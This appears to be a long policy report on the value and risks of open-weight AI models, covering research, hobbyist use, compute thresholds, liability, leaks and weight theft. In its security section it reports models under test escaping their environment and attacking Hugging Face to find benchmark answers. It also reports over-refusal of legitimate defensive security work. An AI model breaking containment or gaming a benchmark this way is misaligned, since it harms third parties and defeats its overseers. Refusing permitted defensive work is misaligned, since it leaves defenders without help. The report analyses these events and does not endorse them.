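Models can also be withdrawn suddenly, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Any experiment under way on those models had to stop.

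A laboratory that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can rerun an experiment as long as it has suitable hardware, although small numerical differences between chips can change some answers. An experiment's conclusion can be true even if nobody can rerun it, and Dong and colleagues measured only whether others could repeat the original runs. If the conclusion concerns language models in general, a test on a newer model may be more informative. But if that test gives a different result, nobody can tell without the original model whether the first study was wrong or the models differ.

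### Confidential data

Researchers who are not allowed to send confidential records to an outside provider can run an open-weight model where the data is kept. In 2024 Isabella Wiest and colleagues ran Llama 2 locally to find signs of liver disease in 500 patient histories from an American hospital database, and compared its answers with those of three medical experts. The 70-billion-parameter version found every case of cirrhosis and correctly ruled it out in 96% of the other patients. It detected confusion in only 76% of the patients who had that symptom.

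Some providers sign contracts that restrict how they store and use customers' data, and some data owners accept this as an alternative to open weights. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that Qwen-8B, a fairly small model, needs about 8 GB of memory just to load, and that not every researcher has the equipment to run such models locally.

### Security research and the Hugging Face investigation

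People who defend computer systems must study attacks, and their requests can resemble an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse such requests, using 2,390 real examples from a national competition in which American students defend computer networks. Leading models refused defensive requests that contained words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. Dong and colleagues point out that similar filters can block legitimate chemists, biologists and nuclear researchers.

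Hugging Face ran into this problem during the intrusion of July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full ability. The models found an unknown flaw in the only program linking their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test.

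They attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. They used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the system that processes uploaded data. One exposed passwords and source code, and the other let them run their own commands. They then collected more credentials and moved through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

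The staff now had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried Claude models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code.

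The staff switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own hardware. According to Brookings, Nvidia had compressed the version they used. Agents built on the model went through the whole log. They reconstructed the order of events, listed traces that would reveal the intruder elsewhere, identified the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials and the attack data stayed on its own machines.

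Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company counts about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups and credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the intruder's encrypted commands. The intruder opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, and read some records of searches. It did not alter any public models.

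The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct urgent and legitimate work. It is weaker evidence that only open weights could have solved the problem. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and nobody has tested how fast Opus or Fable would have been without the refusals. The company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers can also relax their safeguards for vetted defenders, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to such a programme.

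But defenders must arrange such access before an attack, and they can lose it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

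### How much research depends on open weights

Open-weight models are now standard in research on language models. Dong and colleagues found that 53.6% of the ACL papers published since 2023 used at least one, compared with 47.8% that used a closed model from the three big American providers. Many papers used both. At the three main conferences, around 70% of papers used open-weight models. The researchers extracted this information from the papers with Google's Gemma 4, also an open-weight model, and found it about 95% accurate when they checked 100 papers by hand.

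*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026, from many fields beyond language processing. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

These figures show how often researchers use open-weight models, but not whether they need the weights. A researcher may choose Qwen because it costs less than GPT or handles Chinese better, and could switch to a hosted model. Dunivin warns against reading the trend as a commitment to open science, since much of the recent growth came from Chinese models whose developers happened to publish the weights.

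*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much research needs the weights. Of the papers it covers, 36.1% studied or adapted models after their main training and 13.3% studied the main training itself. Most work in both groups requires weights. Another 48.7% studied models in use, and some of that research could use hosted models instead. These counts don't separate out AI safety research, so they can't show what share of safety papers would be impossible without open weights.

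Universities could in principle train their own models, but only small ones. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at 3 or lower out of 5. The same team showed that four GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, could train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. That model learned from about 300 billion tokens, which comes to

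6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 1,800 times as much. At the same speed, the four GPUs would need about 90 years to train it. A larger university cluster would be considerably faster, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than an ordinary research grant.

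### What could continue under a ban

The loss depends heavily on which releases a ban covers. If it applied only to frontier models, most of the academic work described above could continue much as before. The median size of the open-weight models in the ACL papers was 8 billion parameters, and 7- and 8-billion-parameter models made up 44% of the mentions that gave a size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The 70-billion-parameter version would also fall well below the threshold.

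Özcan and colleagues favour rules that vary with a model's capability and demonstrated safety. They note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open weights would cover models with very different risks.

Under a ban on all new releases, scientists could still use existing copies to repeat older experiments and develop interpretability methods. Hospitals could use a model as old as Llama 2 to extract diagnoses from records. The damage would grow as these models aged. In Dunivin's data, Llama's share of papers that used several model families fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026, as researchers moved to newer models. Researchers who kept using old models might also struggle to publish, because reviewers often expect results on the latest ones.

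Security work would probably suffer sooner. GLM-5.2 had come out shortly before Hugging Face needed it. If a ban had stopped new releases a year earlier, its staff would have had to use an older model, and it is unclear whether that would have been good enough.

A ban on Chinese models alone would affect countries unevenly. Among Dunivin's 2026 papers that used a single model family, about 61% of the open-weight choices were Chinese, but that figure includes many papers from China. For papers with no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight family and 18.5% used another open-weight family, so Chinese models made up about a third of the open-weight choices in this group. Many of the researchers in this group who use Chinese models could switch to Llama, Gemma or OLMo, but they would lose some performance and some comparability with earlier work.

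It is harder to judge how well findings from permitted models would apply to stronger ones. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of very different sizes, which suggests that some basic mechanisms carry over. Shao and colleagues found that a result can fail to carry over even between model families of similar size. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic found that, on most of the tasks they studied, the written reasoning of larger, more capable models had less influence on their answers. Someone who had tested only small models would have trusted the written reasoning of large ones too much.

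This problem is limited as long as new open-weight models stay close to the frontier. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap in July at four to seven months. If releasing the weights of frontier models were banned, hosted models would keep improving while the models whose weights academics could study stayed below a fixed limit. Researchers could still develop methods on the weaker models, but someone with access to the stronger ones would have to check whether the findings applied to them.

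### Leaving safety research to developers and governments

Developers are best placed to make that check. They have the weights of their strongest models, the training data, copies saved during training, and far more computing power than a university. They can also switch off safeguards for an experiment, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. Lanham and colleagues could compare models of different sizes because they worked at a company that had trained them. Government institutes can test models from several companies and keep dangerous findings secret. If the greatest risks come from the strongest models, a smaller number of well-equipped teams might do more for safety than thousands of academics working on weaker models.

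The July incident is a problem for this view because it began as an in-house safety test. OpenAI writes that its security team noticed the unusual activity. But according to a Reuters report cited by Forlini, the company didn't realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI later asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved. Outside experts can therefore study closed models when a company invites them, and supervised access could make this routine. However, the company usually decides whom to admit and what they may see.

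*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that private developers currently have limited incentives to work on robust safeguards for open-weight models. A company that sells only hosted models gains little from finding ways to make released weights harder to misuse, though the public would benefit if other developers used them. Governments could fund some of this research.

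Outside researchers can also contradict a developer's claims about its product. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred companies, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts easier safety research among the benefits of open weights, but warns that some models might enable serious misuse if released this way.

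Researchers with ties to closed developers use open weights too. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working partly through an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to invent facts. They found that shifts along these directions during fine-tuning correlated closely with later changes in the model's behaviour. They used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so anyone with a good graphics card can repeat the experiments.

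## Hobbyists and small developers under a ban

Individuals and small groups now make many of the open-weight models that people download. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that independent developers' models accounted for 39% of downloads from the site in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, while the industry share fell from about 70% to 37%. The Decoder links the change to Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, after which small teams and solo developers began building and altering models.

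Much of this work makes existing models easier to run at home. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's August report, counts 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models for local use, of which the Qwen team made only 54.

Qwen is also the most common starting point for new models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted that month. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's count was growing by roughly 180 to 210 models a day. These totals depend on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag.

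Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each. Some are abandoned experiments, and others serve a few people who have no alternative.

### What people do with the models

Many hobbyists run a chatbot on their own computer, often so that their letters, code or diaries stay there. They usually download a model from a site such as Hugging Face and run it with a free program such as Ollama (Clyburn, 2026, *The state of open source AI models in 2025*).

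Open-weight models also help disabled people. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI published in 2022, can caption a conversation for a deaf person without sending the recording to a company. Since 2024, Firefox has used a small local model to draft descriptions of images that people add to PDF files, so that screen readers can read the descriptions aloud.

Mantella, a free add-on for the game Skyrim, lets players talk with the game's characters through a language model that can run on their own machines. In 2021 the text game AI Dungeon, which used OpenAI's models, began filtering what players wrote, and some of them left for services built on open-weight models.

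Small organisations adapt models to languages that large companies serve badly. In 2023 Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Swahili text to use in its messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers.

New companies use open weights to save money and to control their own products. In July 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter that cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network. Nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council. The signatories were arguing against a ban on Chinese models, and the survey covers only one investor's network, so the share among all small businesses may be much lower.

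### What they run them on

Running language models at home became practical in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) recalls running Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a laptop that month.

Home computers can now run much larger models. In *llmfit benchmarks*, a collection of speed tests, one user recorded Google's Gemma 4 26B producing about 94 tokens a second on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, many times faster than anyone reads. The Japanese company Classmethod (2026) measured 108 tokens a second for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer made for AI work, and recommended the model for general use, including in Japanese. Such models can also run on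 laptops if they are compressed more heavily. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to about one bit per weight, which takes up 3.9 GB and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop.

### A student's model and the compute threshold

Suppose a student fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's smaller models, on 100 million tokens of Welsh text and uploads the result to Hugging Face. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes

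6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A training run of about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would take a little over three hours on a rented data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, and would cost about $10 at $3 an hour. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 21 million times higher.

The FRONTIER Act also counts the original training, but the student would still be far below the threshold. Training Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the threshold. Under the EU's rule for modified models, the student would become a provider only by using about 120,000 times as much computation as in this example.

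The threshold could still affect which models the student has to build on. Developers often distill small models from large ones, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to produce versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A company barred from publishing its large model can still publish small ones, and Google already publishes its Gemma models while keeping Gemini hosted. But the student would depend on such companies continuing to find this worthwhile.

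Larger open-weight models are closer to the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to figures from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a hosted model from 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about a seventh of the threshold, and xAI's Grok 4 took five times the threshold. If future open-weight models need as much computation as Grok 4, a ban above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover them, and the student could not use them to write or correct Welsh training examples. Hosted models are an imperfect substitute because some providers' terms forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models.

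A ban with no size limit would affect the student. If it covered publication, the student could train the Welsh model but not share it. If it covered possession, even the downloaded copy of Qwen would be illegal. Export controls would probably not affect the student, because of the publication exemption.

### Liability for a modified model

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is aimed at frontier developers, so it would probably not cover the student, but a state law or a broader version of the federal one might. Suppose a shopkeeper connects the Welsh model to the shop's email account, and the model sends one customer's address to another. If the law made everyone who altered a model liable for its actions, the customer could sue the student, even though the student never knew the shop existed.

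In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal proposes a narrower rule, that people should answer for the choices they controlled. The shopkeeper decided that the program could read the address book and send messages without approval, and so would bear most of the responsibility. The student would answer for training the model and describing it honestly. Similarly, Drupal's developers handle security flaws in its code but are not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with it.

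The rule is hard to apply in some cases, such as when the student accidentally weakens the model's safeguards and publishes a version that refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original. It is unclear whether someone controls an effect they did not know about. A court could ask whether the student took reasonable care, but it would then have to decide how much testing to expect from someone with a $10 budget.

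Individuals are also more exposed to liability than companies. A limited company usually protects its owners' homes from its creditors, but a student who uploads a model in their own name has no such protection. The disclaimer in a typical open-source licence does not help much either, because it applies to people who accept the licence, not to a stranger whom the model harms.

### A ban on Chinese models

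A ban based on a model's country of origin would affect a student who fine-tunes one, however little computation the training takes. Under Senator Hawley's S.321, a student who already had a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model, might still be free to fine-tune it in Welsh. But a person in Ohio who later downloaded the student's Welsh model from a European website might be importing Chinese technology.

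Some models combine work from more than one country. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B began as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which DeepSeek then trained further on answers from R1. Its architecture and most of its training are American, while its reasoning ability is largely Chinese. A hobbyist who wanted to obey a ban would have to trace such histories, often from an anonymous uploader's description.

The student could start again with an American model. Google's Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages, compared with 119 for Qwen3, and repeating the training would cost another $10 and take some evenings. A small company that had tested and tuned a product around Qwen would need more time and money to switch. Switching would also depend on American developers continuing to release models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that people choose Chinese models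 partly because American releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan around them.

No such ban was in force by autumn 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the US government had not even added Chinese developers to the Entity List over accusations that they distilled American models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that rules aimed at services and transactions are more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on a free file. If so, the government is more likely to put pressure on the website that hosts a hobbyist's model than on the hobbyist.

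### What hosts remove

A host can't examine every upload closely. At an hour per model, reviewing the new Qwen derivatives alone would take about 25 full-time reviewers. Hosts earn little from a model with 200 downloads, but a fine or lawsuit over it could be expensive. Where the law is unclear, the cheapest response is to delete the model or block a whole category.

Hosts have so far removed models unevenly. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a user's version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that the user had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that similar models stayed up, including others by the same user. The site's policy forbids models designed for gaining unauthorised access, but removing a model's refusals does not show what the model is for. In July the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having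 had their refusals removed. Novelists and security testers use such models, as do criminals. In an earlier political case, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated President Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of President Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

These examples show inconsistency more than excessive caution, and in some areas hosts have done too little. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation. Transformer sent the company links to such models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and the company removed some of them. Legal duties could make hosts act sooner. But a filter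 that looked for certain labels or for models derived from Chinese ones could also delete the Welsh model, and the student would need a quick way to appeal.

Removal may also just move the models elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people because of pressure from payment processors. 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord, saved the files and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, another large site, which accepted them. Even if the law bound all the large sites, people could still share files directly between their computers. After news that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face, some users pointed to indexes for such sharing, including HuggingBay and Llama Garden, according to 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*. Files there are harder to find and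 to check for malicious code, which would deter most people looking for a Welsh writing aid but not someone determined to get a banned model.

### The cost of complying

Legal checks cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one. If a safety test cost $20,000, a student who trained a model for $10 would pay 2,000 times as much for the test as for the training. The same test would add 0.002% to the spending of a company that spends $1 billion on AI. In a draft federal law, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, makes the related argument that differing state rules particularly burden startups and open-source groups, but the draft gives no cost figures.

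Evidence from privacy law suggests that the effect can occur. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology companies. The market also became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share. Websites apparently preferred large suppliers that seemed safer.

Some AI developers and hosts have left a market. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025, saying a company of its size could not manage the duties in Britain's Online Safety Act. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, published in September 2024, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, though the dispute was mainly about data protection rather than rules on open weights. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South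 Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Hobbyists in the EU could still find the files for these models but could not legally build on them.

### How much a narrow law would leave alone

Most current proposals aim to spare small developers these burdens. The House draft of June 2026 placed its duties on frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and a California Assembly analysis described a similar limit in a 2025 state bill. Critics accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a ban on open weights, which he denied in July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing only for sufficiently capable models.

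Such a law would not affect most current use. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, and those above 100 billion account for only about 1%. Few individuals have the hardware to run the largest models at home. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded in August, so even a halt to new releases would not have removed the most popular ones.

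The download figures overstate the point somewhat. Many very small models are components of search and document systems, which download them automatically, and there are far more small models than large ones. When Hugging Face compared the most popular models in each size group, those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion.

People can use a large open-weight model without owning the hardware, because any company with enough servers can offer it. Competition among these companies keeps the price low. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a widely used index, cost $4.81. A ban on releasing the weights of models above a compute threshold might therefore harm hobbyists and small companies more by raising prices than by taking away models they could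 run at home.

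## Copies, leaks, theft and foreign releases

A ban on publishing weights would still leave a determined actor several ways to get them, some much harder than others. Someone might find an old copy in an evening, but stealing weights from a well-defended company might require the resources of an intelligence agency.

### Copies already downloaded

The American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. A ban passed in December 2026 would leave criminals with every model they had saved by then. A saved copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would be roughly as capable as the best closed models were in September 2026. The copy would not get worse with age, and its owner could improve it somewhat by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools.

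People can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights with little expertise and at little cost, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

An opportunist who had not saved a copy of a model would have to find someone who had. This would be easy for popular models and harder for obscure ones. Some models on Hugging Face have so few downloads that they might disappear if the site deleted them. Few people keep copies of the largest models, but one person with a 1.4 TB file and a fast connection can supply many others.

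A ban on possession would add a threat of punishment, but police rarely search a private hard disk unless they already suspect its owner. Export controls have a similar weakness. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export rules can work only at the right chokepoints, the places many users have to go through.

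### Leaks by people with access

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how people then shared the files through torrents, which let users copy a file from one another without a central website. The four models had between 7 and 65 billion parameters and together took up about 235 GB. Someone also asked Meta, on its code page, to add the torrent link to the official instructions.

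Meta said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing with researchers. It also sent takedown notices to websites, but the files kept spreading. Within about a week, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops with llama.cpp. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak had produced the worst outcome, in which most of the public still couldn't easily use the model but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". That was a fair description of the first days, but hobbyists soon wrote programs that made the model easy for many ordinary users too, so the approval process did not hold back opportunists for long either.

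The second leak began on 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face. Somebody posted a link on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model's prompt format matched the one used by the French company Mistral, and that it scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had built from Llama 2. Mensch suggested in a comment on the page that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but did not ask for the file to be removed.

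Mistral had put a watermark in the file. A watermark can help a company trace a leak and may discourage leaking, but it can't retrieve a leaked file.

Both leaks apparently came from people outside the company who had received the weights legitimately. This risk grows with the number of such people. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does so is

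1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 3% for 30 people and 63% for 1,000. The true value of p is unknown and surely varies from person to person. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how few people should have access. Some thought weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

A ban on publishing weights that still let developers share them privately with customers and testers would not remove the risk of leaks. It might also give some people a political reason to leak weights, since many programmers believe strongly in open software.

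### Theft and the five security levels

For a report on what it would take to stop outsiders and employees from stealing a frontier model's weights, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. The researchers listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and found real-world examples of most of them. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company.

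Each RAND security level is the protection needed against one of these classes. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also have all the measures from levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Skilled individuals, capable groups making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
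| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Tightly limited access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few strongest cyber powers | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

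The size of a frontier model helps its defenders. If a data centre allowed only one megabyte a second to leave the system that stores the weights, a thief would need

1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1.4 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 16 days, to send out a 1.4 TB file. Staff would have time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, however. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought that they would fail and would also get in the way of legitimate work.

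In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from government security agencies. The experts agreed much less about the higher levels than about the lower ones. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The public record can't settle this disagreement, because victims often don't discover advanced attacks for years and governments keep many of them secret.

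### How secure developers are in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. RAND was more cautious in July 2026, writing that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Outsiders can't check this properly because companies keep the details of their defences secret, partly to avoid helping attackers.

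In its roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic says it hopes to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal weights, but it does not promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of unknown software flaws, and Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers. The company lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, but it blacked out caveats on six of them.

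Recent incidents suggest simpler failures still happen. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access for about two weeks, until Anthropic learned of it and cut them off within 90 minutes. Anthropic could do this only because the contractors had never obtained the weights.

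Developers must also protect weights in more than one place. In February Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own, so copies are presumably stored in several companies' data centres. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo the strong protection of other copies.

Some of the harder measures are now under way. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype to test how such a network would affect its work and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the corresponding physical security.

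A ban on open release would not prevent theft, and might encourage it. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as companies close other routes to a powerful model without safeguards. A ban would close another such route. Developers that would otherwise have published their weights would also need to protect them for years, and a small company's defences may be closer to SL1 than SL3.

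States are the thieves most likely to succeed, and they usually keep what they steal to themselves, but secrets can leak from governments too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. About a month after one release, North Korean hackers used a tool from it in the WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in British hospitals and many other organisations.

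### Foreign releases and the limit on delay

Most people who want to misuse a model don't need to steal one if a foreign developer publishes something comparable. This limits what a ban in one country can achieve.

Suppose that a country's developers would publish a model with a certain ability at time T₁, and that developers in the rest of the world will publish one at time T₂. Without a ban, anyone who relies on public releases gets the ability at the earlier of the two dates. With a ban, they must wait until T₂. If d = T₂ − T₁, the delay is

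max(0, d).

If American developers would publish the weights of a model with a new ability in March and foreign developers would do so in June, an American ban delays access to that ability by three months. If the foreign model comes first, the ban delays nothing. The delay doesn't build up from one generation of models to the next. If foreign releases are never more than three months behind, a ban that lasts ten years still leaves the people it targets at most three months behind where they would have been.

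OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 gives a rough idea of d. OpenAI had postponed the release for more safety tests, in which it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests, as Özcan and colleagues note. A ban on gpt-oss would therefore have delayed public access to this level of capability by only a few weeks, and the first models to offer it would have come with less information about their dangers.

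The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese, so an American ban on releasing weights would not have delayed access to that level of general ability. It might still have delayed access to a particular dangerous ability, since a country could trail in general ability but lead in biology, for example. Most published rankings do not measure dangerous abilities separately.

The limit assumes that foreign developers would release the same models at the same time with or without the ban. If they depend on American open-weight models for ideas or training material, they might slow down, and the delay would exceed d. If a banned model leaked, the delay would be shorter. Even a brief delay can help defenders repair software or prepare for an attack, provided they have access to the stronger model in the meantime.

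Foreign open-weight models come mainly from China, where most AI laboratories publish their weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. American threats have not stopped these laboratories. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions over the alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot was then preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, later that year.

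China's own government could have more effect. Its talks on export limits reportedly included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a three-tier system in which developers could freely publish models with basic abilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. An article in Tech Policy Press concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

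If several countries adopted the same ban, d would be how far their best open-weight model was ahead of the best one from any other country. If the United States and China both stopped releasing weights, and the best remaining model came from a French company eight months behind, the joint ban would delay public access by eight months. Each additional country with a strong developer would lengthen the delay by joining.

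### Whether a ban can be enforced

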